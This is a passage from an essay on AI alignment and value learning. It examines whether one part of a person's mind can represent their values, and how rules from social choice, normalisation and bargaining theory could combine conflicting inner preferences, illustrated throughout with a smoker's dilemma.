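Suppose an analyst ran all those tests and found two subagents in the smoker. She could still avoid combining their values if only one of them held his real values. Much of the appeal of this one-part view is that it saves work. If one system in the brain is coherent and the others are crude shortcuts, the analyst can find the coherent system's utility function and treat the rest of the man's behavior as error. She doesn't have to decide how many points of craving equal a point of health.

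### The hidden utility function

In *The Human's Hidden Utility Function (Maybe)*, Luke Muehlhauser suggested that one part's values might stand for the whole person's. People don't choose as if they had a utility function, and he thought this might be because three controllers contribute to their choices: model-based, model-free and Pavlovian. Perhaps the model-based controller, the planner, has something like a utility function that stays hidden because the brain saves effort by also using the other two. Muehlhauser thought that on reflection he might accept an extrapolation of the planner's preferences as his own values and reject the other controllers' outputs. He admitted that nobody knew whether the planner's preferences were coherent.

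He hoped the idea would help with coherent extrapolated volition, AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal for an AI that would do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. Yudkowsky distrusted the shortcut because it would make the problem much easier. He suspected that people who threw away the other two controllers would later discover that love and friendship had been in them.

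One of Muehlhauser's readers described how this could happen. Natural selection acted only on the three controllers' combined output, so the planner may undervalue anything that another controller has always supported. Suppose the smoker's planner gives 8 points to an evening's overtime and 5 to visiting a sick friend. His affection for the friend adds 15 points to the visit through another controller, for a total of 20, so he visits his friend. An AI that used only the planner's values would send him to work, even though those values are coherent.

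The planner may also depend on the other controllers for its aims. One commenter suggested that the built-in responses supply the basic values, and the planner learns to value whatever predicts them. This is close to Steven Byrnes's account, in which evolved circuits correct a planner's desires. If this account is right, we could still extract the planner's current goals, but we would lose the process that corrects them.

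Another reader worried about his own moral inhibitions. He often reasoned in ways he considered almost sociopathic, and strong feelings had kept him from acting on the conclusions. He asked what would happen if those feelings came entirely from the two discarded controllers. His account is only introspection, and nobody on the thread showed that affection or conscience belongs to one controller. The planner can also predict the effects of the other controllers, so its predictions may include the smoker feeling terrible if he neglected his friend. But an AI that could change his feelings might satisfy such a planner by removing the guilt.

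### The long-run self in economics

Economists often do something similar when they measure welfare. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) describes the long-run criterion as one common way to evaluate policies with Laibson's formula for impatience. This criterion keeps the ordinary discount factor *δ* and drops *β*, the extra penalty for delay. It treats the extra impatience as a failure of self-control that has nothing to do with the person's good. In the dual-self models, this amounts to counting only the patient self.

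Suppose smoking tonight gives the smoker 6 points tonight, and abstaining gives him 10 points tomorrow. If *β* is 0.5 and *δ* is 1, the two options are worth:

| When or how we evaluate them | Smoke tonight | Abstain |
|---|---|---|
| In the morning | 3 | 5 |
| In the evening | 6 | 5 |
| By the long-run criterion | 6 | 10 |

The long-run criterion favours the morning choice. Bernheim and Rangel instead count an option *x* as better than *y* only if the person never chooses *y* when *x* is available. The smoker chooses differently in the morning and the evening, so neither option counts as better. If abstaining brought 13 points, it would be worth 6.5 at both times, so he would always choose it and it would count as better. Bernheim and Rangel prove that these rankings never form a cycle, and that no other criterion makes finer distinctions without sometimes overruling a choice. The drawback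 is that their criterion can't rank the options when a person's choices conflict, which is exactly when people want help.

They also explain why choices alone can't settle which of the two to trust. Someone might say the smoker sees more clearly in the morning, when temptation is far away. Someone else might say he properly appreciates the relief only in the evening, and thinks about it too abstractly in the morning. We could ask him to choose which of his choices should count, but he would have to do so before the evening, and the dispute is about whether to trust choices made at a distance. Asking him to choose between ways of choosing would raise the same question again.

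Bernheim and Rangel do allow us to disregard some choices. One of their examples is an American in Britain who looks left, sees no traffic and steps in front of a car coming from the right. His choice doesn't show that he wanted to be hit, because he misunderstood his options. They argue that something similar happens in addiction, where cues associated with a drug disrupt the brain's forecasts of reward. We have a reason to disregard the smoker's evening choice if the sight of an ashtray makes him expect more relief than a cigarette will give him, but not if his forecast is accurate and he simply wants the relief.

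Another approach counts only choices that fix a whole spending plan at once. For an ordinary budget, the best plan is then the one the person prefers at the first moment. Plans that differ in the first period can be compared only in that period, because nobody can later choose what they have already consumed. The earliest self's preference therefore prevails because that self has more to choose from, which is no evidence that it judges better.

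### The inner rational agent

*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) criticises a wider form of this approach. Many behavioural economists treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen without them. For example, Thaler and Sunstein's *Nudge* (2008) describes bad decisions as ones that people wouldn't have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues argue that this treats each person as a perfectly rational inner agent trapped in a psychological shell that feeds it bad information and carries out its decisions badly.

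Evidence of inconsistency isn't enough to work out what such an agent would want. In one experiment, students who had been given a coffee mug typically asked for $7.12 to give it up, while students who could choose between a mug and money typically valued the mug at $3.12. Owning a mug rather than being offered one seems a poor reason to more than double its value, but we can't tell from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

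Infante and colleagues argue this with a thought experiment. Joe is choosing between cream cake and fruit in a cafeteria, and he takes whichever is nearer the front of the counter. SuperReasoner has the same feelings as Joe, but unlimited intelligence, information, attention and self-control. He knows how much pleasure the cake would give him and how much good the fruit would do him. If his reasons don't settle whether the pleasure or the health benefit matters more, he makes no mistake by taking whichever food is nearer the front. Removing every fault in Joe's reasoning may therefore leave his choices as inconsistent as before. SuperReasoner could make his choices consistent by inventing a fixed ranking, but it would be strange to say that Joe had held that ranking all along.

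Infante and colleagues argue against identifying the inner agent with the deliberate System 2, as an economist might. They say System 2 evolved later and mainly helps System 1 with problems it can't solve. We have no reason to expect System 2 to produce a complete set of preferences on its own.

Their critique is weaker against the smoker than against the mug experiment. They accept that a two-system model may reasonably describe a drug user who repeatedly tries to quit and fails. They also accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, such as paying more than necessary for the same electricity, where the options differ only in price. But the smoker has to weigh relief against health, and even a flawless reasoner might not have reasons that determine how to weigh them.

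One reply to the critique is that nobody needs to believe in an inner agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purified preferences in terms of structural rather than procedural rationality. Roughly, structural rationality concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, while procedural rationality concerns how they reason. This answers the complaint about psychology, but there may be several ways to make the attitudes fit. For example, the smoker would become consistent if we removed either his craving or his fear.

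Infante and colleagues suggest a more modest aim, which they call regularisation. An economist studying unemployment may have to give each worker one home address, even though some have two and some have none. This makes the data usable but doesn't reveal where anyone really lives. Similarly, a doctor could reconcile a patient's inconsistent answers to choose a treatment. An AI could do this with the smoker's values, but its designers couldn't claim to have found his hidden utility function.

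### Values that a person endorses

Instead of looking for the most coherent part, we could ask which of his desires the smoker sides with. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt developed this idea in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971). Wanting a cigarette is a first-order desire, and wanting to be rid of that desire is a second-order desire. Frankfurt was especially interested in second-order volitions, which are desires that a particular desire be the one that moves you to act. Under his definitions, as set out in *Frankfurt's Theory*, a person must have second-order volitions. A creature without them is a wanton, which acts on its desires without caring which ones move it to act.

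Frankfurt compared two drug addicts. Both want the drug, and both may also want to stop. The unwilling addict wants to act on his desire to stop, so when he takes the drug he acts on a desire he rejects. The wanton addict has no preference about which desire he acts on. The smoker seems to be an unwilling addict, and on this test his concern for his health represents him better than his craving does, however strong the craving. Frankfurt was explaining free will, but an AI could use the same test to decide which of a person's desires to serve.

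June Ku's construction uses higher-order values in a similar way, to decide which first-order values survive. Ku says that people's conscious desires and first-order moral views matter little unless they are endorsed by the standards people implicitly appeal to when they reflect. She doesn't settle what those standards are, but suspects they amount to some form of reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts general principles and particular judgements until they fit together.

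Peeters's *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* describes two objections to Frankfurt. One is that a second-order desire is "higher" only because it is about another desire, which doesn't explain why it should have more authority. The other, which the philosopher Gary Watson raised in 1975, is that the test leads to a regress. If the smoker's desires need the support of a second-order desire, that desire may need the support of a third-order one. For example, he may want his fear for his lungs to win, but also wish he weren't the kind of person who lets fear run his life. We need a reason to stop at the second order, because we will never reach an answer if we keep going.

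Frankfurt's first reply was that a person can commit to a desire decisively and leave no further question open. He later compared this to checking a sum, where someone confident of the answer can stop because they expect every further check to agree. Critics objected that deciding to stop doesn't settle a question that is still open. In the 1990s Frankfurt argued instead that a person identifies with a desire when they are satisfied with it, meaning that they have no inclination to change. Satisfaction of this kind requires no further desire, so the regress ends. But a man can also stop resisting his craving because he is depressed or tired, and that seems a poor reason to count it among his values.

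Other philosophers explain a desire's authority differently. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) divides hierarchical theories into structural ones, such as Frankfurt's and Michael Bratman's, and procedural ones, such as those of Gerald Dworkin, John Christman and Alfred Mele. For Bratman, authority comes from a person's policies about which desires to treat as reasons, because these policies unify a life over time. Procedural theories look at how a desire arose or how the person came to endorse it. The smoker's fear, for example, might not count if he acquired it through hypnosis. Watson gave up the hierarchy and distinguished what people merely want from what they value, meaning what they would describe in a cool moment as part of a good life. This avoids the regress but again favours the cool moment, which brings back Bernheim and Rangel's dispute about morning and evening choices.

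Ku's construction faces a form of the regress too. Ku says we can judge whether a higher-order standard is rational only by appealing to another such standard, unless the standard applies to itself. A standard that applies to itself stops the regress but isn't necessarily good. For example, "Trust whatever you feel at nine in the evening" passes its own test if the smoker considers it at nine in the evening.

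### Huckleberry Finn

In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck's sympathy is better than the judgement he endorses. He travels down the Mississippi with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck has learned the morality of a slave-owning town and believes that helping Jim means stealing from Miss Watson, who has never harmed him. His conscience troubles him so much that he sets out in a canoe to report Jim. Two armed men looking for runaways ask whether the man on his raft is white or black. Huck tries to tell the truth but can't, and says the man is white. Afterwards he blames himself for being weak.

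In "The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn" (1974), the philosopher Jonathan Bennett described the episode as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality, and thought sympathy should win. He contrasted Huck with Heinrich Himmler, who thought that the SS had to overcome any sympathy for its victims. Frankfurt's test gives the wrong answer in both cases. In the canoe, Huck wants his desire to report Jim to be the one he acts on, so his sympathy counts as an outside force, like an addict's craving. An AI that served only the desires Huck endorsed would help him turn Jim in.

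Bennett accepted that it can be right to act against sympathy. A mother whose sick child screams at the sight of a doctor, for example, may have to act against her feelings. So we can't save the view that one part's values stand for the whole person's by always choosing the feeling part. In the smoker's case, that might mean choosing the craving.

Nomy Arpaly argues in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003) that Huck's refusal is more than a passing impulse. On the raft he has come to see that Jim hopes, fears and cares about people as he does, and he responds to this even though he never turns it into an argument. He acts for a good moral reason without recognising it as one. If she is right, the sympathy is as much Huck's own as his conscience is, and his conscious judgement is a poor guide to what he cares about. That makes it harder to defend endorsement by saying that Huck has bad values and an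 accurate reading of his values would show this.

Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder had proposed a different test in 1999, based on how well a motive fits with the rest of a person's beliefs and desires. Huck's sympathy does well on this test because it fits with his friendship with Jim and much of what Huck has learned about him. The smoker's concern for his lungs probably does better than his craving, since it fits with his other plans. But if cigarettes have been part of his friendships and his working day for thirty years, the difference may be small.

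Ku could answer that Huck's higher-order standards differ from what he consciously believes in the canoe. If they amount to reflective equilibrium, his reaction to Jim would count as evidence against the rule that people can be property, and he might end up rejecting it. Later in the novel he tears up a letter that would have betrayed Jim, though he still expects to go to hell for it. This is the best reply available, but it gives up much of the one-part view, because Huck's sympathy now helps determine his values. It also doesn't guarantee a good result, since someone with Himmler's convictions might make his attitudes consistent by getting rid of his sympathy.

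### Can we choose a part without judging its values?

Overruling one part of a brain is easiest to justify when that part is factually wrong. A stored value is supposed to predict reward, so one that leads an animal to press a lever for poisoned cheese is wrong by its own standard. We can correct it without deciding what the animal ought to want. But this justification applies only to a part's estimates, so it doesn't help when two parts agree on the facts but have different values.

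We can't use coherence to choose between the smoker's two parts, because each has a consistent ranking. If anything, a rule that favoured coherence would favour narrow parts, because a part that wants only one thing has fewer opportunities to contradict itself.

Which values the man endorses depends on which parts of him can endorse anything. If the craving is too simple to have desires about other desires, only the health part can reject the other, so its values prevail. If the craving can use the man's full powers of reflection, he may wish at nine in the evening that he worried less about his lungs, and each part then rejects the other. Dai's suggestion that only a conscious part matters morally is openly a value judgement, and so is the preference for what someone wants when calm over what he wants in moments of strong desire.

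*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* finds a similar choice behind the economists' methods, which differ mainly in the principle they use to infer a person's welfare from their behaviour. One principle is roughly that a person's good shouldn't depend on the context in which they choose, and the other is that the person's own choices should be the final authority. We can't determine from behaviour which principle to adopt.

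The value judgement can still be modest. People who disagree about smoking could avoid judging cigarettes directly by agreeing to respect whatever standards the smoker holds on reflection. But Huck's case shows that they might reject the results of this rule when a person's standards are bad enough. If they then favor the part of the person with better values, they are using their own values to decide which of the person's values count.

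## If every part counts, by what rule can their values be combined?

An analyst who doesn't want to choose between the smoker's two parts can count both and combine their values. The rule she uses to combine them can matter as much as the choice of part would have. The smoker's options are A, a pack a day; B, a few cigarettes a day; and C, none. Part 1 is the craving, and part 2 is the fear for his lungs.

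| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to part 1 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Value to part 2 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Sum | 10 | 9 | 5 |
| Sum after scaling each part from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Product | 0 | 18 | 0 |

Adding the points favours A. If she first rescales each part's values so that its worst option gets 0 and its best gets 1, adding them favours B. Multiplying the two values, a simple case of a bargaining rule that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, also favours B.

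These rules need different information. Some aggregation rules use only each part's ranking of the options, but all three in the table also use intensities, or how much more a part values one option than another. Part 1's intensities show that it would rather have B for certain, which it values at 6, than a coin toss between A and C, which is worth 5 on average. They don't show whether a point to part 1 matters as much as a point to part 2, so adding the values also requires a common scale. Nash's rule doesn't need a common scale, but it does need a disagreement point, which is what each part would get if they failed to agree. When an option's results are uncertain, the analyst also needs beliefs about them, and the parts' beliefs may differ.

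Choosing a rule for combining values is itself a normative decision, as Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*. They also distinguish combining the values that bear on a choice from combining the judgements of different people. The smoker's parts could fit either case. If they are considerations he weighs, he might reasonably decide that one matters less, but if they are more like people, each may have a claim that the other can't cancel.

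### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked which rules could turn several people's rankings into one ranking for the group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives his conditions in their usual modern form:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works whatever rankings the people have.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, possibly with ties but never with a cycle.
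- Weak Pareto: if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- Nondictatorship: no single person's strict preferences prevail in every case.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of two options depends only on how the people rank those two.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions when there are three or more options. A rule that always copies one person's ranking fails only nondictatorship. Majority voting on each pair of options fails only social ordering, because it can produce a cycle.

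Arrow left out intensities because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. Without them, the smoker's case has only the rankings A, B, C for part 1 and C, B, A for part 2. These are exact opposites, so every vote between two options is a tie. The rankings don't show that B is a good compromise, because they would be the same if each part thought B barely better than its worst option.

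### Voting inside one head

The mathematician Kenneth May suggested that a person who judges options by several criteria can produce the same cycles as a group of voters. In an experiment he reported in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (1954), 62 college students chose between imaginary marriage partners, two at a time.

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
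| Intelligence | *x* | *y* | *z* |
| Beauty | *y* | *z* | *x* |
| Wealth | *z* | *x* | *y* |

Partner *x* beats *y* on two of the three criteria, *y* beats *z* on two, and *z* beats *x* on two. Seventeen of the students chose in this circular pattern. May concluded that they had picked the partner in each pair who was better on most of the criteria.

Careless answers don't explain the result well. If all the students had answered at random, about 8 would have produced this cycle and about 8 the opposite one, which none of them did. But the result could also arise without majority rule, if a single criterion, picked at random, decided each answer. The option that ranked higher on two of the three criteria would then win each pair with probability 2/3, and a student would complete May's cycle with probability (2/3)³, or 8/27. About 18 of the 62 students would do so, very close to the 17 May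 found, and about 2 would produce the opposite cycle.

Amos Tversky's 1969 evidence for cycles in choices between gambles faces a similar difficulty, because, as *Risky decision making* points out, it could have come from a mixture of consistent rankings. In *Predictably intransitive preferences*, Butler and Pogrebna (2018) designed lotteries to encourage cycles and found that a cycle could be the most common pattern, even after considering explanations that combined consistent preferences with chance. So people can apparently have cyclic preferences, but neither experiment shows that the criteria behind them are agents.

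In 1986 the economists Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause applied Arrow's theorem to a single decision-maker, in a chapter whose title refers to Goethe's Faust, who complains that two souls live in his breast. If a person's several rankings take the place of Arrow's voters, the theorem implies that no rule meeting the other four conditions can always give the person a consistent overall ranking. Vienneau (2010) notes in *Faustian Agents* that putting the options to a series of votes doesn't help, because the winner depends on the order of the votes. With May's partners, a student who compares *x* with *y* and then the winner with *z* ends up with *z*, but one who starts with *y* and *z* ends up with *x*. Krause later called a person's way of choosing from such rankings their "character". Two smokers with the same craving and the same fear could differ in character, so an analyst who knew only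 their parts couldn't tell what either would choose.

The philosopher Gregory Kavka approached such conflicts differently. His *Is Individual Choice Less Problematic than Collective Choice?* (1991) questioned the common assumption that a person's choices are easier to explain than a group's. According to Musialik and Musialik's *Multiple Utility Concepts* (2019), he suggested that some choices are the outcome of a game between subagents, each trying to maximise one value. The choice then depends on the rules of the game as well as on the subagents' rankings. Musialik and Musialik see an advantage in this, because players in a game don't need to measure their gains on a common scale, whereas giving weights to two values assumes that such a scale exists.

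We can turn the smoker's table into a game in which each part either insists on its favourite or gives way. If both give way, he smokes a few cigarettes a day. If only one insists, it gets its favourite. If both insist, he buys a pack every evening and throws the rest away every morning, which is worth 2 points to the craving and 1 to the fear.

| | Part 2 gives way | Part 2 insists |
|---|---|---|
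| Part 1 gives way | 6, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Part 1 insists | 10, 0 | 2, 1 |

The first number in each cell is part 1's value. Each part does better by insisting, whatever the other does, so they end up with 2 and 1 when they could have had 6 and 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma, one of Kavka's examples of an internal game. The game may well describe how the man behaves, but an AI that took its outcome as his values would preserve a routine both parts want to escape. A theory of how subagents interact therefore can't replace a rule for combining their values.

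### Do Arrow's conditions hold within a person?

The philosopher Susan Hurley denied that Arrow's theorem applies to someone who weighs moral values. A voter could have had different preferences, but a criterion such as kindness can rank a given set of options in only one way. The rule for combining criteria therefore needn't meet Arrow's condition of unrestricted domain, which requires it to handle every combination of rankings. Fixed criteria can still produce majority cycles, however. Gaertner (2018), in *Kenneth Arrow’s impossibility theorem*, gives an example in which an engineer compares designs by weight, power relative to weight and cost, and some of the designs form a majority cycle.

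Hurley's argument also suits criteria better than cravings, since the smoker's craving ranks the options differently after dinner. And a general rule for reading values from brains needs to work on many combinations of parts. In *Plural Identities and Preference Formation* (2019), Binder gives a similar reason for imposing unrestricted domain within a person, since people have different sets of identities and the same procedure should work for all of them. She then looks for restrictions that would help, and finds that majority rule gives a consistent ranking if a person's values overlap in a certain way. The smoker's two rankings are exact opposites, so overlap is unlikely to help him much.

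Requiring a single consistent ranking is more natural for a person than for a society. Levi (1982) discusses the economist James Buchanan's complaint that this condition treats a society as an entity with its own ends. Few people would object to treating a human being that way, although the smoker's preferences may have gaps. We could weaken the condition by requiring strict preference to be transitive but not indifference. But Allan Gibbard showed that, if we keep Arrow's other conditions, this gives power to an oligarchy. The whole strictly prefers one option to another when every oligarch does, but any oligarch can block a strict preference that goes against its own. The committee of members with vetoes in John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* has the same structure.

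Giving up nondictatorship leads back to the one-part view. Gaertner reports that the philosopher Marcel Weber recommends this for choosing between scientific theories, with fruitfulness as the dictator. Giving up independence has more supporters. Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, considers independence an unfortunate condition and blames Arrow's adoption of it on logical positivism, which distrusted claims nobody could check by observation.

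The best-known rule that violates independence is the Borda count, which gives an option more points the higher each voter ranks it. If a voter places ten other options between two candidates, their points differ widely. That gap may be reasonable evidence of how strongly the voter prefers one to the other, but its size depends on which other options are on the list. The Borda count doesn't help the smoker either, because if each part gives 2 points to its favourite, 1 to its second choice and 0 to its last, all three options get 2 points.

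Arrow's ban on comparing utilities seems easier to drop within one person, who must somehow compare relief with health to act. Neuroscientists have found brain activity that tracks the value of many different goods, which might supply a common scale. But such a signal would measure how strongly each part influences the choice. If the craving has more influence because nicotine has altered the man's learning, that is a poor reason to give its satisfaction more weight.

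Grades require less information than a numerical scale. If an odd number of voters each grade every option as "good", "acceptable" or "terrible", ranking the options by their median grade satisfies Arrow's conditions, reworded for grades. But the voters have to mean roughly the same thing by "good". If they may set the thresholds very differently, Arrow's impossibility result returns in a slightly different form. A craving doesn't grade anything, so the analyst would have to decide what counts as "good" for it, and she would then be comparing the parts' values herself.

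### Putting both parts on one scale

Harsanyi's theorem supports a weighted sum of the parts' utilities but doesn't supply the weights. Let *w* be the number of part 1's points that one point to part 2 is worth. The totals are then

A: 10, B: 6 + 3*w*, C: 5*w*.

A wins if *w* is below 4/3, B wins if it is between 4/3 and 3, and C wins if it is above 3. The sum in the first table sets *w* at 1, which assumes that the analyst's two measurements share a unit. If she had measured the craving in tenths of a point, the same rule would have given the craving ten times the influence.

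Scaling each part's values from 0 to 1 avoids this problem. Part 1's values cover 10 points and part 2's cover 5, so *w* is 2 and B wins. The rule assumes that moving from the worst option to the best matters equally to each part, which may be false. If part 2 were a mild dislike of the smell of smoke, the gap between its best and worst options would still count as much as the craving's.

The result also depends on the worst option the analyst has thought of. Suppose she adds option D, a foul-tasting chewing tobacco that is as unhealthy as a pack a day. Part 1 values it at −10 and part 2 at 0. Part 1's values now cover 20 points, so *w* rises to 4 and the choice changes from B to C. The man gives up cigarettes completely because of a product that neither part would choose. Arrow's independence condition rules out this kind of effect.

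Variance normalisation uses every option instead of only the best and the worst. It rescales the values so that every part has the same variance, which is the average squared distance of its values from their mean. In the original table, part 1's variance is 16.9 and part 2's is 4.2. Their square roots are 4.11 and 2.05, so *w* is again 2 and B wins.

The two methods differ when one part has strong feelings about only a few options. For example, a part might hate one of ten options and be indifferent among the other nine. If it values the hated option at 0 and the others at 1, the standard deviation is 0.3, and dividing by that increases the difference from 1 to 3.3. If another part uses the same two values but likes five options and dislikes five, its standard deviation is 0.5 and its difference becomes 2. The first part therefore gets more influence over the option it hates, to make up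 for having no influence over the choice among the rest.

William MacAskill, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord (2020) defended variance normalisation as a way of giving each side equal influence. They were concerned mainly with moral uncertainty, where you don't know which moral theory is right and the theories measure value in different units. The method fits the smoker's problem well in one respect, because his parts may also lack a common unit. But someone unsure about two moral theories can weight each by its probability of being true. The smoker's craving and fear aren't rival hypotheses, so they have no such probabilities to use as weights.

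Variance normalisation doesn't solve the chewing tobacco problem. With D on the list, *w* comes to about 3.6, and C wins again. Variance also depends on how finely the analyst divides the options. If she lists giving up with patches, giving up with gum and giving up without help as separate options, she changes both variances, even if neither part cares about the difference. Anyone who uses either method has to defend one list of options as the right one to normalise over.

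### Bargaining between the parts

Nash's rule chooses the outcome that maximises

(*u*₁ − *d*₁)(*u*₂ − *d*₂),

where *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the parts' utilities from the outcome and *d*₁ and *d*₂ are what they would get without an agreement. Nash derived the rule from four requirements. The outcome shouldn't be one that both sides could improve on. It should treat the sides equally if their positions are the same. It shouldn't depend on the units in which either side measures its utility, and it shouldn't change if an option that wasn't chosen disappears.

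With *d*₁ and *d*₂ both at zero, B scores 18 and the other options score zero. Multiplying all of part 2's values by a hundred would give B 1,800 and leave the others at zero, so a part can't gain by stating its wishes in larger numbers. Adding the chewing tobacco doesn't change the result, as long as the disagreement point stays the same. B also beats every lottery over the options.

The disagreement point is the difficult assumption. Setting it at zero for both parts uses the value of each part's worst option, but no outcome in the table gives both parts zero, so it is hard to say what would happen if they disagreed. A more realistic choice is the man's present routine of buying and throwing away, which is worth 2 and 1. B then scores 4 × 2 = 8 and still wins. But suppose that without an agreement the man always acted on the craving. The disagreement point is then A itself, at 10 and 0.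 No other option is worth as much to the craving, so the man carries on smoking a pack a day.

Nash's rule therefore favors whichever part can do more without the other's consent. This is reasonable for predicting a deal between two companies, but harder to defend as an account of what is good for the smoker, because the part with the most control over his evenings may have gained it through addiction. If the conscious part of Wei Dai's toy agent could take over permanently, its disagreement point would already give it everything it wanted, and bargaining would give the other part nothing.

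Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt applied Nash's rule to moral uncertainty in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. They treat a person's decision as a bargain between internal parts, each committed to a different moral theory. Nash's rule gives less influence to an improbable theory under which the stakes are enormous than maximising a probability-weighted sum of the theories' values does. They still tentatively concluded that the weighted sum was the better approach.

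With any bargaining rule, it is hard to decide how much the parts should bargain over at once. If the health part cares more about exercise than about cigarettes, it could give way on cigarettes in return for a daily run, but only if the parts settle both questions together. An analyst who looks at one decision at a time would miss that deal, but treating the man's whole life as a single negotiation would require knowing far more about what each part would accept.

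The parliamentary model, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in 2009, also came from work on moral uncertainty. Each theory is given delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to its probability, and the delegates negotiate and vote. Under majority rule, the delegates of a theory with 51 per cent of the seats could ignore the rest. Bostrom suggested that the delegates negotiate as though each option's chance of winning equalled its share of the vote, even though the option with the most votes actually wins.

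Suppose the smoker's parts have equal numbers of delegates. If they can't agree, the delegates expect a 50 per cent chance of A and a 50 per cent chance of C, worth 5 points to part 1 and 2.5 to part 2. B gives them 6 and 3, so both sides vote for it. They can reach this compromise without anyone comparing the craving's points with the fear's, but the delegates must be able to calculate and keep a bargain. A craving may be unable to do this, so the analyst would have to give it a representative far more capable than the craving itself. She would also have to specify how the delegates negotiate, since the parliamentary model doesn't and different procedures could lead to different deals.

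### Parts with different beliefs

So far both parts have known what each option would bring. In *Servant of Many Masters* (2017), Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell studied a machine that acts for several people whose beliefs and utilities differ. They asked which plans are Pareto-optimal when each person judges the plans by their own beliefs. A plan is Pareto-optimal if no other plan would be better for one person without being worse for another.

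A plan of this kind maximises a weighted sum of the expected utilities, but the weights don't stay fixed as the machine learns more. If *w*ᵢ is person *i*'s starting weight and *P*ᵢ(*o*) is the probability that the person originally gave to what the machine has since observed, the weight becomes proportional to

*w*ᵢ*P*ᵢ(*o*).

The plan gives more weight to people whose beliefs predicted the observations well, because each person's expected utility multiplies the value of a result by the probability that the person gives to the observations leading up to it. When the machine reaches a particular set of observations, those probabilities still multiply the values in the sum.

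Suppose the smoker has a cough. Part 1 is 80 per cent sure that it will clear up within a month, and part 2 is 80 per cent sure that it won't. The result has no effect on the values in the table, but the parts could bet on it by agreeing on A if the cough clears up and C if it doesn't. Part 1 expects 0.8 × 10 = 8 points from this plan and part 2 expects 0.8 × 5 = 4, so both prefer it to B, which would give them 6 and 3.

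Let *w* start at 2, as it did after scaling. If the cough persists, *w* rises to 8 and C wins, because part 2 gave that result four times the probability that part 1 did. If the cough clears up, *w* falls to 0.5 and A wins. Neither part's values have become more important in either case. The losing part has less weight because it lost a bet that it had accepted expecting to win.

Such bets may not be wise for a person's parts, whose agreement to bet is another case of Mongin's spurious unanimity. Someone who averaged the two parts' beliefs would put the chance of recovery at 50 per cent and value the bet at 5 points to part 1 and 2.5 to part 2, so both would do better with B. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler's rule would allow the smoker to refuse the bet. Critch and Russell's result is hard to avoid for business partners who would otherwise walk away from a joint project, but it has less force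 for two parts of one brain, which can't leave and have access to the same evidence.

The result would matter more for a patient whose hemispheres received different information. Even then, it would usually make more sense to share the information before comparing values. Otherwise a hemisphere might lose influence over the rest of the patient's life because it happened to miss a warning.

### Combining whole rankings or fragments

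June Ku's construction combines whole utility functions, but the version in *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* uses only their rankings. One way to find a centre of gravity among rankings would be to choose the one that disagrees with the others about the fewest pairs of options. This gives no answer in the smoker's case. Each of the six possible rankings of A, B and C without ties disagrees with one part or the other about each of the three pairs, so each has three disagreements in total.

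This example also shows the problem with lotteries that Ku conceded. Both parts prefer B to a coin toss between A and C, part 1 by 6 to 5 and part 2 by 3 to 2.5. If part 1 valued B at 4 and part 2 valued it at 2, their rankings would be the same, but both would prefer the coin toss. So a rule based only on those rankings couldn't always follow the parts' preferences, even when they agreed.

Ku agreed to rank lotteries too, which reveals the intensity of the parts' preferences if they follow expected utility theory. Part 1 is indifferent between B and a 60 per cent chance of A with a 40 per cent chance of C, and part 2 is indifferent between B and a 60 per cent chance of C with a 40 per cent chance of A. So B is worth 0.6 to each on its own scale from 0 to 1. But the economist Amartya Sen showed that Arrow's result still holds when a rule uses intensities, unless we can also compare them between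 people. Ku's revised rule would still need a way to compare the parts' utility functions, or have to give up one of Arrow's conditions.

A commenter on Ku's summary also noticed that merging two outcomes that everyone treats as the same changes the distances between rankings, and so may change the compromise. Ku's initial version assumes that a list of distinct outcomes is available, perhaps from the AI's own model of the world. Her rule therefore depends on how finely the model divides outcomes, much as variance normalisation depends on how finely an analyst divides the options.

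Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, proposed in *Research Agenda v0.9* (2019) to start with much smaller pieces, which he calls partial preferences. A partial preference is a comparison a person makes in a mental model of a limited situation. Climbing the stairs, the smoker may imagine arriving out of breath and arriving comfortably, and prefer the second. He isn't comparing complete lives, and he may not have thought about what he would have to give up. Armstrong's method collects many such comparisons, extends them to situations the person hasn't considered, puts them on a common scale and takes a weighted sum. Preferences about preferences, such as the smoker's wish to care less about cigarettes, can then change the weights.

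For example, if the smoker imagines a quiet evening and prefers A to B by 4 points, and on another occasion prefers B to C by 6, these two comparisons are enough to reconstruct part 1's values in the table. We can use Armstrong's method without deciding whether they belong to a subagent or finding the boundary between the craving and the rest of the man. The method can also include a passing thought about breathlessness that would be too small to count as an agent.

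That makes it a promising way to avoid counting agents, but the comparisons still need a common scale. The stairs and the quiet evening are different mental models, and a strong preference in one may amount to very little in the other. The method can also distort a comparison by extending it beyond the situation that produced it. The smoker's dislike of being out of breath on the stairs may tell us little about how he feels after a long run. Armstrong accepts that different reasonable choices of scale and weight would lead to different utility functions, and he aims for one that is adequate instead of uniquely correct. For the smoker, an adequate function might rank either B or C first, and choosing between them would require preferences, his own or somebody else's, about how to settle such conflicts.

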